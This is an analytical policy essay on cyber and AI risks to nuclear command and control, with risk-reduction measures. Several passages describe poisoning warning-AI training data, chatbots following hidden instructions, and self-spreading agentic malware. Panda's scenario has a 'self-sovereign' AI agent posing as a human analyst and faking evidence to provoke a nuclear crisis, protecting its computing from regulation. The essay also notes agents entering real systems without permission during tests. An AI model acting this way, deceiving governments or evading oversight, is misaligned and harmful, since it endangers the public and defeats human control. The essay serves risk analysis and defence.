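The government could limit this harm by proving the claim wrong. Engineers can compare a machine's software with a trusted copy, which could settle the matter quickly for that machine. Checking the whole force would take much longer, and engineers might have no trusted copy for old equipment or for chips from an outside supplier. GAO found that some military staff could not tell an intrusion from an ordinary crash, which suggests that an initial report of no intrusion might be unreliable.

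American officials have disagreed about how confident to be in these systems. In 2013 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, warned that the country could not count on its most important computer systems to keep working under attack by a skilled and well-funded enemy. The government's 2018 review of nuclear policy acknowledged the cyber threat but maintained that NC3 "remains assured and effective." Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer side with the board, arguing that any such assurance can at best be true when it is given.

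That argument is persuasive, but the deterrent can still work after someone finds a flaw. An enemy considering a first strike would have to be confident that nearly all the weapons would fail, including those on submarines. The owner may start to worry long before the enemy is that confident. How rival governments might react to such doubts is a separate problem.

### AI as a target

AI that helps staff interpret warnings and intelligence gives an intruder something new to attack. Agahi writes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026) that American early-warning systems are already partly automated but rely on people to interpret the information. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit is looking into AI that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections analysts might miss.

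AI could help reduce false alarms. In 2024, Northrop Grumman was developing software for the Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is a missile, with the aim of reducing false tracks. Agahi adds that AI could detect malfunctioning sensors, which would help because technical faults have caused several false alarms. Such a system might have flagged the random 2s of June 1980 in seconds.

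But a program that combines satellite and radar data could create the same weakness as the single computer in the two-sensor example. If staff see only the program's conclusion, corrupting it can stop two good sensors from serving as independent checks. This is a reason to display the separate readings beside the AI's assessment.

An intruder could attack such a program by corrupting the data it learns from, which is called data poisoning. If the intruder relabeled enough past records of harmless objects as missiles, a program trained on those records might later raise false alarms. The fault would be in the trained model, and nothing on the live network would look wrong. Developers can look for the fault by testing the model on separately kept records that they know are correct. The records contain no real nuclear attacks, so developers have to test partly on simulations.

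An intruder can also cause a sound model to go wrong by feeding it misleading inputs. One false shipping document among thousands could lead a chatbot to a false conclusion, and language models sometimes follow instructions hidden in the text they read. The intruder might need access only to an outside source that the model uses, not to the military network. Analysts could catch this by tracing the conclusion back to its sources and checking whether it depends on a single document.

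Outdated data can cause harm even without an attacker. On February 28, 2026, during the war with Iran, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. In a letter, three senators cited public reports that an AI targeting system had relied on outdated geographic data (IANS, *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, 2026), but the senators' material does not independently establish this.

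People may also trust an AI summary too much because it is fluent and saves them from reading the originals. This misplaced trust makes the other two weaknesses more dangerous and can cause trouble on its own.

### The report about a Chinese ship

In September, Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed a case of this for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. That spring, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated in the US military, stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. The cause was an error by an AI system and the people using it, not an attack, and nothing public suggests that an intruder was involved.

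According to CNN's account, as reported in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft were in the air when officials checked the underlying intelligence, found the mistake and called off the operation. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying.

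The second use of AI put the claim in a format that readers associated with an analyst's checked work, without adding any evidence. An agent inside a military network could presumably write a false report in the same format, but it would also need a way to circulate the report under a trusted name.

CNN based its story on four unnamed people familiar with the episode, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a Special Operations Command analyst with discovering that AI had produced the report, whereas Schuler credits officials who reexamined the intelligence. Which account is right matters because a routine check is more reassuring than one person's luck or persistence. According to CNN, different parts of the military use different AI tools and safety procedures, and there is no single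 standard for verifying the tools' output.

One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war." Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, goes further, arguing that the incident could have led to human extinction. That would have required the boarding to go ahead, China to respond with force and the fighting to become nuclear, and either government could have chosen not to escalate. The incident more directly shows the importance of verification. The mistake involved no nuclear command system, yet it set off a military operation against a nuclear-armed state's ship. It was still possible to recall the aircraft after someone read the original intelligence, but staff assessing a missile warning would have only minutes to check the evidence behind it.

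## Could a hidden intrusion lead states into nuclear war by mistake?

A hidden intrusion could lead a government to overestimate its own strength, misread its enemy's intentions or blame the wrong attacker. In a crisis, any of these mistakes could make nuclear war more likely. Nobody has publicly documented an intrusion that brought two nuclear states close to war, so the arguments rest on theory, war games and the record of less serious cyberattacks.

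### An advantage that nobody can reveal

Nuclear weapons deter an enemy only if the enemy knows about them. The Soviet Union paraded its missiles through Red Square and let American satellites watch its bases, which did it little harm because no defense could stop every missile. But a cyberattack depends on secrecy, because a victim who learns of it can usually repair the flaw that made it possible. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) argue in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* that this difference makes it dangerous to combine the two. A state that has secretly gained the ability to disable its enemy's nuclear forces is stronger than the enemy thinks, but would lose the advantage by revealing it. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem.

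A simple example with invented numbers shows how it could lead to war. States A and B both claim an island, and each can either stand firm or back down. A state gains 10 points if it stands firm and the other backs down, and loses 10 if it backs down itself. If both stand firm, they fight a nuclear war that costs each of them 1,000. Let q be one state's estimate of the chance that the other will stand firm. Standing firm is then the better choice only if

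10(1 − q) − 1,000q > −10,

which means that q must be below about 2 percent. Fear of war makes both states cautious.

Now suppose A has secretly planted malware that would keep nearly all of B's missiles from launching. A expects to lose only 5 points in a war, less than it would lose by backing down, so it will stand firm whatever B does. B doesn't know about the malware and assumes that A still fears losing 1,000 points. B therefore puts the chance of A standing firm at 1 percent and stands firm itself, and the two states go to war. B would have backed down if it had known about the malware. But if A had told B, B would have removed the malware, and A would have been as vulnerable as before.

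The result depends heavily on A's confidence in its malware. If the malware works with probability p, A's average loss from war is 5p + 1,000(1 − p). That is smaller than its loss from backing down only if p is above about 99.5 percent. A could hardly be that confident in agentic malware with no link to its sender, because it couldn't check what the malware had done. But even if A were less sure, it would take more risks than it would without the malware. At 90 percent confidence, it would stand firm as long as it put the chance of B standing firm below about 17 percent, up from 2 percent without the malware.

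B might also discover the malware during the crisis. If B can't remove it in time, it may accept a compromise, because it now knows how badly a war would go, or it may rush to launch its missiles while some still work. If B does remove it, neither side has an advantage any more, but B has learned that A was preparing to disarm it. Gartzke and Lindsay add that B could give way or panic over malware that doesn't exist.

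Some evidence suggests that states want this kind of advantage. Gartzke and Lindsay describe Canopy Wing, an alleged American program that East German intelligence learned about from classified documents during the Cold War. It reportedly included plans to block Soviet communications just before an attack and to send false orders in computer-simulated voices. The Soviet Union would have restored its communications, so blocking them would have achieved little without an immediate strike on Soviet weapons.

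The idea that malware could disable nearly all of a large nuclear force is only an assumption. Gartzke and Lindsay think the danger is greatest between a strong state and a weak one, such as the United States and North Korea, because the strong state is more likely to succeed in an intrusion and the weak one is less likely to notice it. They describe the overall effect as a slight increase in a very small risk. Lindsay later listed 21 ways cyber operations could lead to nuclear escalation and judged only four plausible without many further assumptions. He considered the commitment problem the most dangerous of the 21 because even clear-thinking leaders could fall into it.

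### What players did with a secret advantage

The best experimental evidence comes from *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023), which reports a war game with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country in a dispute with an equally strong neighbor. In the first scenario, the neighbor stirred up a revolt in a disputed region. In the second, it invaded and was considering a nuclear attack.

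The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of four situations. Some teams had a cyberweapon that would probably stop the neighbor from launching nuclear weapons. Others learned that the neighbor had such a weapon against them. For the remaining teams, either both of these were true or neither was.

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 9 percent did, and all of them had the cyberweapon. Among teams that had the cyberweapon and no weakness of their own, 21 percent used nuclear weapons, compared with 11 percent of teams that had both the cyberweapon and a weakness. Teams with the cyberweapon also tended to combine it with air strikes or special forces raids on the neighbor's nuclear forces.

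Learning of a weakness mostly made players careful. Among players whose teams had only the weakness, 60 percent in the first scenario and 48 percent in the second said it led to nuclear restraint. This is evidence against the common argument that a state will launch early because it fears losing control of its weapons. However, some teams responded by letting lower-ranking commanders launch nuclear weapons or by automating the decision. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons even if the neighbor had attacked only the command network. In that case, a successful intrusion could have started a nuclear war without any false order or false warning.

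Players also trusted cyberweapons more than they had reason to. The researchers described the weapon and the weakness in nearly the same words, including the same uncertainties. In the second scenario, 82 percent of the teams with only the weapon used it, and just over 30 percent of the teams without one included one in their plans anyway. A leader with the same trust in cyberweapons might not ask for 99.5 percent confidence.

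These results call for some caution. Nine percent of 115 teams is about ten, so the difference between 21 and 11 percent comes from only a few teams. Only 16 percent of the players said they had nuclear expertise, and the researchers deliberately made the cyberweapon more powerful than a real one would probably be. The game supports the claim that a secret advantage makes leaders bolder, but because the teams didn't play against each other, it can't show whether a bold attacker and an unsuspecting victim would end up at war.

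Such findings can also depend on the method. *Evidence of the unthinkable* compared a survey with a war game on a related question, whether tailored nuclear weapons make escalation more likely. The survey suggested that they do, but the war game showed a weaker effect. People may be more aggressive when they answer a questionnaire than when they have to argue with colleagues about what to do.

### Spying or preparing to attack?

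An intruder needs much the same access to spy on a network as to sabotage it. Lindsay points out that a state might spy on a rival's command network for a defensive reason, such as checking that the rival has a working deterrent. But the victim would have to consider that the malware might also carry destructive code or download it later. Stuxnet, for example, gathered information at Natanz before it damaged anything.

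Agentic malware would probably make this problem worse. Analysts could infer much of Stuxnet's purpose from its code, because the worm looked for the specific equipment at Natanz. An agent could use the same general tools to copy or delete files, so its purpose would be in its instructions. If investigators recovered instructions in plain language, they might learn more than they usually do from code. But the sender could have planted false instructions, and a government with minutes to decide might have no analysis.

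Entanglement, the use of the same systems for nuclear and conventional missions, adds a second source of confusion. Acton (2018), in *Escalation Through Entanglement*, argues that non-nuclear weapons increasingly threaten command and communications systems that serve both missions. Suppose a satellite detects nuclear missile launches and also helps defend troops against conventional ones. An enemy in a conventional war might disable it to protect its own conventional missiles, and the satellite's owner could mistake this for the start of a nuclear attack.

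*Escalation through Entanglement* calls this mechanism "misinterpreted warning". It also describes a "damage-limitation window", in which a state fears it will soon lose the ability to find and destroy enemy nuclear weapons and feels pressure to strike them while it still can. A cyberattack could create either kind of pressure without destroying anything. The attacker might not know that the computer it entered also served nuclear forces.

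The risk that a hidden intrusion leads to nuclear war by mistake probably depends on the design of the network. Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, argues that an attack on one of many sensors should have little effect, because the others still provide data. The centers that process this data are more tempting targets, since there are fewer of them and they serve both nuclear and conventional missions. Schneider expects shared systems with a few large centers to carry the highest risk of unintended nuclear escalation, and considers false data more dangerous than a failed machine, because operators may stop trusting any of the data they see. These predictions come from network theory, and there are no cases to test them on.

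Some analysts think entanglement is less dangerous than this, or even useful. The Atlantic Council's *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?* notes that the United States and other countries have struck systems that could serve both nuclear and conventional missions without causing a nuclear war. It adds that leaders may avoid attacking such systems because the risk is too great, an effect it calls "deterrence through entanglement." This works only if the attacker knows which systems serve both missions. A human planner might know, but an agent looking for a route through a network could enter one of these systems without recognizing it.

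A missile strike leaves visible damage, so the victim can judge how much it has lost. But a government that discovers an intrusion may not know how many other machines the intruder has reached. It could easily assume the worst, especially if it already expected an attack. There is little evidence on how different governments would react. Dvorkin, Topychkanov and colleagues explain in *Entanglement* that American authors had almost entirely dominated the debate before the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, brought in teams from Russia and China.

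### Malware that its sender cannot recall

A state may use agentic malware to spy on a conventional military network, only for the malware to spread to computers that support nuclear forces. If the malware has no link to an operator, the state can't order it to stop and may not learn where it has gone until the victim complains.

Good evidence supports parts of this scenario. Stuxnet spread to computers far from Natanz, although it didn't sabotage anything in those places, and the developer of the ARTEX hacking tool couldn't recall the copies that other people had made. Guan and colleagues' experimental worm had no central point that anyone could switch off. The rest is conjecture, because no state is publicly known to have lost control of an agent inside another state's military network.

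The victim might not believe a sender that admits what happened and offers to help. The sender could provide a copy of the original program so that defenders know what to look for, but Guan and colleagues' worm sometimes changed its own code after a failure, so the copies in the victim's network might no longer match. The victim would also wonder whether the sender had handed over everything, and might be unable to tell an honest explanation from a cover story. By sharing the program, the sender would also give up a valuable spying tool.

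An automatic expiry date would limit the damage if the agent couldn't alter it. But until the victim had examined the code, it would have to take the sender's word for the date. In the meantime, the victim might disconnect machines or raise the alert level of its forces, and the sender might mistake those steps for preparations to attack.

Identifying who is behind an intrusion may be easier than some scenarios assume. Lindsay doubts that many groups could seriously damage a nuclear command network, and a crisis usually makes one suspect obvious. Specialists disagreed for weeks about which Russian group had attacked Poland's energy system in 2025, but that was a narrower question than which country was responsible. But an obvious suspect also makes it easier to blame the wrong state, because investigators may look less hard for evidence against anyone else.

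Even if the victim correctly identified who sent the agent, it might not know what the sender intended. The sender could have ordered the agent into the nuclear network, failed to restrict it, or not known it was there. The difference would matter a great deal to a government deciding whether to raise its nuclear alert level, but the agent's own records might be the only evidence of which had happened.

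### A war that a third party starts

A catalytic nuclear war is one that a third party causes between two other states. Johnson (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, explains that the name comes from chemistry, where a catalyst sets off a reaction without being consumed by it. During the Cold War, the main fear was that a small or new nuclear power would deliberately cause a war between the United States and the Soviet Union, but this never happened.

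Johnson thinks technology has made the idea more plausible. Attacking early-warning radars or satellites is probably too difficult for most non-state groups, but AI could make it easier. A third party could also spread false information during a crisis without entering any military network. People under pressure tend to make quick, intuitive judgments, and Johnson expects a flood of information to make this worse.

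His main example is a false news report from 2016. The website AWD News wrote that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack if it interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defense minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan had nuclear weapons too. Israel's defense ministry then said the report was false. The case is good evidence that a senior official may react in public before checking a story. But Asif only posted a tweet, and it would have taken much more to make Pakistan prepare its weapons.

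Futter (2016), in *Nuclear Weapons in the Cyber Age*, worries about third parties worsening a crisis between the United States and Russia, partly because both keep many missiles on high alert. An attacker might use a false flag, making an operation look like someone else's work. Gartzke and Lindsay mention an Israeli war game about a regional conflict in which the United States and Russia nearly clashed after cyberattacks. That was only one exercise, and a near clash is still far from a nuclear exchange.

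The main weakness of the catalytic argument is the third party's motive. Lindsay notes that the third party would have to expect to benefit from starting a nuclear war, and that the two states would have to be both gullible and impulsive. A small country would suffer from fallout and economic collapse even if nobody attacked it. An apocalyptic terrorist group might not care, but would probably lack the skill.

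It is easier to see why a third party might want a crisis that stops short of war. A country might, for instance, provoke one in the hope that a nuclear-armed ally would come to its defense, and then be unable to control the crisis. The third party could also be harder to identify than a state using a cyberattack to coerce a rival. The coercing state has to say what it wants, which reveals its interests, while a third party trying to set two others against each other has good reason to stay silent.

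### An AI agent as the third party

Panda (2026), in *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War*, suggests that the third party could itself be a "self-sovereign" AI agent, which could earn the money to pay for its own computing and keep running without people. Such an agent would be harder to shut down than one in a known company's data center. CNAS, a Washington think tank, describes such agents in its report *Sovereign Agents* as a path to irreversible loss of control. According to Euronews' *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents' could evade every kill switch* (2026), the report also calls them a threat to national security.

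Panda's agent wouldn't need to enter a nuclear system. In one of his scenarios, an agent poses online as a human analyst of a country's missile program and builds a record of being right. During a crisis, it publishes false but consistent evidence that the country has moved nuclear warheads to a forward base. The rival's intelligence analysts trust the account because it has never been wrong, and their government raises its alert level. In other scenarios, the agent pays a militia to start violence along a disputed border, or sends false messages between the two governments over a poorly protected channel.

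The agent might do this to protect its computing power. Panda imagines two nuclear states that both try to regulate advanced AI, and their efforts threaten the machines the agent runs on. A crisis between the two states could distract them from regulating AI. If one state discovered the agent's involvement, it might still believe its rival was controlling the agent.

Some of the premises are much better supported than others. During tests, AI agents have entered real organizations' systems without permission, so unintended intrusions are documented. Current models can also easily create fake experts and false documents. But Panda writes that the world is probably getting closer to a self-sovereign AI, which implies that there isn't a clear example yet. His scenarios also assume that the agent could sustain its deception under scrutiny from intelligence agencies, which may have capable AI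 systems of their own.

An agent that wanted to keep running would have a strong reason to avoid nuclear war, because it would need power stations, chip factories and data centers. It is therefore more likely to cause a crisis through recklessness or a mistaken prediction than to want a war. Panda says reasonably well-aligned agents shouldn't deliberately aim for war, and worries more about what they might do in pursuit of ordinary goals. The scenario deserves some attention, but it has less direct evidence than the other arguments here.

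### Reasons to expect restraint

Cyber operations have rarely led to more violence. Schneider's 2026 article reviews studies of large numbers of past incidents, cyberattacks during conventional wars, war games and survey experiments. These suggest that cyber operations don't make crises more violent and may sometimes calm them. One possible reason is that a cyberattack gives a government a way to act without using force. Its effects are also usually temporary, and it seems to provoke less anger than a physical attack.

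The record is reassuring about ordinary cyberattacks, but it is weaker evidence about nuclear command because none of the known cases involved the discovery of destructive malware in a nuclear command network during a crisis. Researchers also can't count intrusions that governments kept secret. In *Cyber-Operations and the Misunderstood Doomsday Machine*, Buchanan (2017) disputed political scientist Joshua Rovner's earlier argument that states use cyber capabilities openly and see little blowback.

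Leaders also have strong reasons to doubt a single warning, since launching in response to a false one would bring nuclear war on their own country. Lindsay writes that there have been hundreds or even thousands of false alarms, some during crises, and that none led to a launch. He leaves open whether this was good luck or good organization. Leaders who know that malware might be in their warning system have even more reason to wait for confirmation.

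States can wait before launching if some of their weapons would survive a first strike. A country with missile submarines hidden at sea, for example, doesn't need to launch within minutes because it can retaliate later. This greatly weakens the argument that a damaged command network would force a state to use its weapons or lose them. Arceneaux (2023) objects in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* that many strategists take the ability to retaliate for granted, although a weak command system can undermine it. A surviving submarine is of limited use if nobody can send it an order. Britain's letters of last resort partly solve that problem, but a country with a few land-based missiles and one main command center has no such protection, so its leaders may feel much more pressure to act early.

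AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that people have worried too much about machines deciding to start a nuclear war. It cites a King's College London study in which AI models chose to use nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulated crises, but argues that a political leader is very unlikely to hand such a decision to AI. It predicts that AI will instead raise the risk of war through arms races, miscalculation and weapons that leave leaders less time to think. Before the First World War, for example, many leaders wrongly believed that new technology favored whoever attacked first, and the article describes a similar belief about AI today.

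This is a good argument against fears of a computer that launches missiles on its own, but a weaker one against the dangers of a hidden intrusion, which arise mostly through human decisions. In the two-state example, both leaders reasoned sensibly from what they believed, but B's belief was wrong because A had kept its malware secret.

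## What would lower the risk?

Most measures that would lower the risk don't require agreements between states. A state can contain intruders, repair flaws, practice with false data and give its leaders more time to decide. Agreements could also help, but neither side can easily check whether the other is complying. Most of the evidence for these measures comes from ordinary networks, because governments don't publish how well they defend their nuclear ones.

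### Containing an intruder

Dividing a network limits how far malware can spread. Undivided networks helped both Guan and colleagues' worm and the attackers who stopped the Polish heating plant. In a divided network, an intruder has to get through a guarded crossing to reach each new part. Someone has to set rules for what may pass each crossing and keep them current. An outdated rule could block a genuine order in a crisis, violating the "always" half of the always/never requirement.

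A one-way link enforces such a rule with hardware. In a common design, an optical fiber has a light source at one end and only a light detector at the other, so no software can make data flow backward. The link is most useful when it points outward from a sensitive system. Engineers in an ordinary office can watch the equipment for faults, while an intruder in that office can't send anything to it. But the receiver can't signal that a message arrived garbled, so the sender has to repeat anything important. One-way links suit monitoring better than conversations between commanders, who need replies.

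Varied equipment keeps a single flaw from affecting every system and helps keep separate checks independent. But two designs have more flaws between them than one, so an intruder is more likely to get into at least one system, though less likely to get into all of them. This tradeoff suits launch orders, which need only one working route. It is less clearly good for warning, where a single corrupted sensor can cause alarm and staff have to work out which reading to believe. The owner also pays for two sets of spare parts, tests and training.

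Simple backups, such as voice lines and printed codes, help if the computers fail. After cyberattacks on Ukraine's power companies, crews restored power within hours because they could still work the breakers by hand, which is good evidence for such backups. Backups help less against deception, since staff have to suspect the main system before they turn to another one. AI can imitate voices, so a phone call needs a code as well.

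Supply-chain checks address malware that arrives inside a new part. Chips are especially hard to check because a thorough inspection may destroy them. If someone has altered one chip in a hundred, an inspector would have to examine 299 randomly chosen chips to have a 95 percent chance of including an altered one (1 − 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.95), and might not recognize it even then. A rare command system may not contain that many chips of one type. Hiding the customer's identity from suppliers may be cheaper. An attacker would then have to alter many more parts, and someone would be more likely to notice.

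### Finding flaws first

Repairing a flaw in a nuclear system can take much longer than finding it. Before the equipment enters service, engineers test that it works when needed and does not act otherwise, and officials certify it based on those tests. A patch changes the software, so the old results may no longer apply and engineers have to repeat the tests. Technicians may then have to carry the patch to each site and take equipment out of use to install it. This caution is reasonable because a faulty patch could disable a command network without any attack. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

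AI can speed up the search for flaws. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that the Pentagon is already bringing AI into NC3 cybersecurity, but that nuclear uses are a lower priority than planning, intelligence and office work. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) lists features that make an AI application less risky in a nuclear setting, including time for human review, clear criteria for judging the results and the ability to isolate the system if it fails. An AI that searches a copy of the code on a separate computer could have all of these. An agent that changes settings on the live network would have fewer, because it may act before anyone can review its actions.

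Whether AI favors the attacker or the defender depends on who has the source code and how quickly the defender repairs flaws. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a command system has 20 exploitable flaws. A defender with the source code finds each one with probability 0.9, and an attacker without it finds each one with probability 0.2. Before repairs, the attacker has a 99 percent chance of finding at least one flaw (1 − 0.8²⁰). After the defender repairs every flaw it found, the chance that a given flaw remains and the attacker finds it is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so the attacker's chance of finding at least one falls to 33 percent (1 − 0.98²⁰).

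But if certification takes a year, the attacker still has the 99 percent chance during that year. If he steals the code and searches as well as the defender, he has an 85 percent chance even after the repairs (1 − 0.91²⁰). The example assumes the two searches are independent, which is probably too pessimistic, because strong models may well miss the same flaws.

AI probably helps defenders more than attackers in finding flaws in secret equipment, but slow repairs cancel much of that advantage. Certifying repairs faster might help more than using a better model. While staff wait for a repair, they can sometimes protect a flawed machine by switching off the feature that contains the flaw or removing a connection to it.

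### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review is an independent examination of a state's nuclear weapons and command systems for ways that someone could use a weapon by accident, by mistake or without authority. *Guarding the unthinkable* (Berghofer, 2025) reports that the United States is the only nuclear-armed state publicly known to have carried out comprehensive reviews of this kind. The first, chaired by Ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick, ran from 1990 to 1992. Berghofer links it to the Navy's decision in the late 1990s to add coded control devices to its Trident submarine missiles, good evidence that a review can lead to hardware changes.

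Congress ordered the second review in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2022. The review covered the weapons, NC3 and the systems that detect and assess attacks. It was meant to find safeguards against unauthorized, inadvertent or mistaken use, including use in response to a false warning, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The Fail-Safe Review*.

The review ended in 2024, but its findings are not public. Berghofer assumed in October 2025 that Congress had not heard the results, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* states that Congress has received a briefing. The organization worked with Congress to get the review, so it is probably right, and the briefing may have come after Berghofer wrote. Berghofer also found that the Trump administration had made no public statement about carrying out the recommendations. There is no public evidence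 yet that the second review changed anything.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) called for every country with nuclear weapons to conduct new reviews that account for AI. It argues that reviewers may no longer be able to assume that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement is central to decisions, or that engineers can adequately test the technology. It also points out that developers of advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations and that many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI. A useful review would presumably need both kinds of specialist, with access to the actual system diagrams.

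These reviews are easier to start than an arms agreement because they need no negotiation. The Nuclear Threat Initiative and its partners have held workshops with officials and experts from China, France, Britain, India and Pakistan. But a secret review does little to reassure a rival. Berghofer praises France for publishing an outline of its controls, including its separate chains for carrying out nuclear orders and for security, and urges Britain to tell Parliament more.

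The US Code's *Annual assessment of cyber resiliency of nuclear command and control system* (2021) also requires the heads of STRATCOM and Cyber Command to assess together, at least once a year, how well nuclear command would withstand a cyberattack. Breaking Defense reported that Congress later told the Pentagon to produce a plan for acting on the first assessment and a concept for defending NC3. The commanders are partly judging their own work, so their assessments can't replace an outside review. But annual assessments are still useful, because AI agents' hacking ability now changes substantially within months and the two American reviews were three decades apart.

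An article in War on the Rocks proposes that states set a maximum acceptable probability of an accidental launch, much as regulators do for civil nuclear safety. This would make officials examine the whole system, not only whether a human is involved. The limit would work better for chip failures than for intruders, who look for the cases the engineers thought unlikely. Soviet designers also had a numerical target, but nobody could measure whether they had met it.

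### Practicing with false data

Nuclear forces already practice for broken equipment, and they also need to practice for equipment that seems to work but gives false information. In an exercise, the organizers would corrupt one source of data without telling the crew which one. They could measure how long the crew took to notice, whom it phoned, and whether it kept relying on other data that had passed through the same computer.

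The exercise should simulate both real attacks and false alarms. If every warning in the test were false, a crew that had learned to reject all warnings would get a perfect score, but it would fail in a war. Organizers should therefore count both the false warnings that the crew believed and the true ones that it dismissed.

Such exercises cost little compared with new equipment, but organizers have to keep the simulated data off live displays to avoid another false alarm like the one in 1979. In the tests on American weapons, operators overlooked intruders who had made little effort to hide, which is a good argument for this training. No published results establish how much it would improve the performance of nuclear crews.

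### More time to decide

With a day to decide instead of ten minutes, a leader could have engineers inspect the warning computers rather than having to trust them. In *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe*, Andreasen (2024) warns that a handful of leaders with only minutes to decide could determine the world's fate. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* recommends moving away from plans for prompt nuclear retaliation.

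A state can lower the risk that malware leads it to launch on a false warning in two main ways. It can lower the alert level of its weapons, for example by storing warheads apart from their missiles, so that nobody can launch them quickly. Or it can keep its weapons on alert but stop planning to launch them before a nuclear explosion has confirmed an attack. States have lowered alert levels without a treaty. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush took American bombers off alert, along with 450 missiles that were due for retirement, and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps about a week later.

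The main objection to lowering alert levels is that weapons that can't launch quickly are easier to destroy, especially missiles in fixed silos, because an enemy knows where they are. A lower alert level could also make a crisis worse, because a state that began to put its warheads back on missiles might appear to be preparing an attack, and whichever side finished first would have a brief advantage. Forces at a low alert level also need more messages and more people to get ready, so an intruder who used malware to cut their communications could do more harm.

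The objection is much weaker for a country with submarines hidden at sea. Such a country could gain most of the extra time by changing its plans without altering its hardware. A rival couldn't verify the change and might not trust it, but the change would still keep the country's own leaders from responding irreversibly to a false warning, which is its main benefit.

### A ban on hacking nuclear command

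Researchers and former officials have long proposed that nuclear states promise not to carry out cyber operations against one another's nuclear command and control networks. Such a promise would address both a state's fear that an intruder in its networks is preparing a disarming strike and the false confidence of a government that has secretly planted malware in a rival's. It would cost little money, but states would have to give up operations they want to carry out.

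Governments have two reasons to put malware in a rival's nuclear command network. One is intelligence, because the network could show whether the rival is preparing its weapons. The other is counterforce, the ability to destroy or disable an enemy's nuclear weapons before they are used, which military planners may want in order to limit the damage of a nuclear war. A ban could allow spying and prohibit sabotage, but a victim who found the malware might not be able to tell which it was for.

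A ban on cyberattacks against nuclear command systems would be even harder to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but no state would let a rival search its command network for malware or inspect its hacking tools. The states would also have to agree on which systems the ban covered. A list of them would help an attacker who intended to cheat, while a vague definition could cover every satellite that serves both nuclear and conventional forces. India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of nuclear facilities every year since 1992 under an agreement not to attack them, but that agreement deals with bombs and missiles, and a strike on a reactor would be much easier to detect than malware.

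An unverified ban could still be useful because it would give governments a reason to tell their own hackers to stay away from nuclear systems, and to refuse to approve self-spreading agents that might enter those systems. Governments could adopt both rules immediately, without a treaty.

A duty to report intrusions may be more realistic than a ban. In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of signs of interference with their missile warning systems or related communications, if the interference could create a risk of nuclear war. The agreement has no expiry date and doesn't require either side to give up weapons or admit inspectors. But it does require a government to tell a possible attacker that it has detected signs of interference.

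### What the United States and China have agreed

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp call China's public agreement a valuable first step. The United States had already promised in its 2022 review of nuclear policy to keep a human involved in every action "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons, as quoted in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. The defense act for fiscal 2025 also calls for a human in the loop, according to AI Frontiers. But the 2024 statement is not a treaty, and Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that governments have still made no formal commitments to renounce AI that decides on its own to launch.

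In September 2026, after Xi's visit to Washington, the United States and China announced in writing a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical except that the White House uses the Trump administration's term "super intelligence". Neither quoted passage defines an incident or sets a deadline for reporting one. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that, shortly before the visit, officials had discussed a notification system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

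Such a channel would be most useful if a state lost control of an agent and wanted to warn the country it had reached. The warning would have to come quickly and through people the other side already knew, which is a reason to test the channel in quiet times. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) make this point in the title of their article, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*. The channel also needs strong authentication, because false messages from an intruder might cause the crisis it is meant to prevent.

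The evidence for what Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November 2026 is weaker. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports a television interview in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the agreement. Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but then spoke only of "major" actions and operations. The first wording could cover choosing targets or scheduling maintenance, while the second might cover little more than starting an attack. None of his quoted remarks mentions nuclear weapons.

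The agreement is so far known only from an official's account of a conversation. Voice of America reported that it appeared in no written statement released after the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how it would work.

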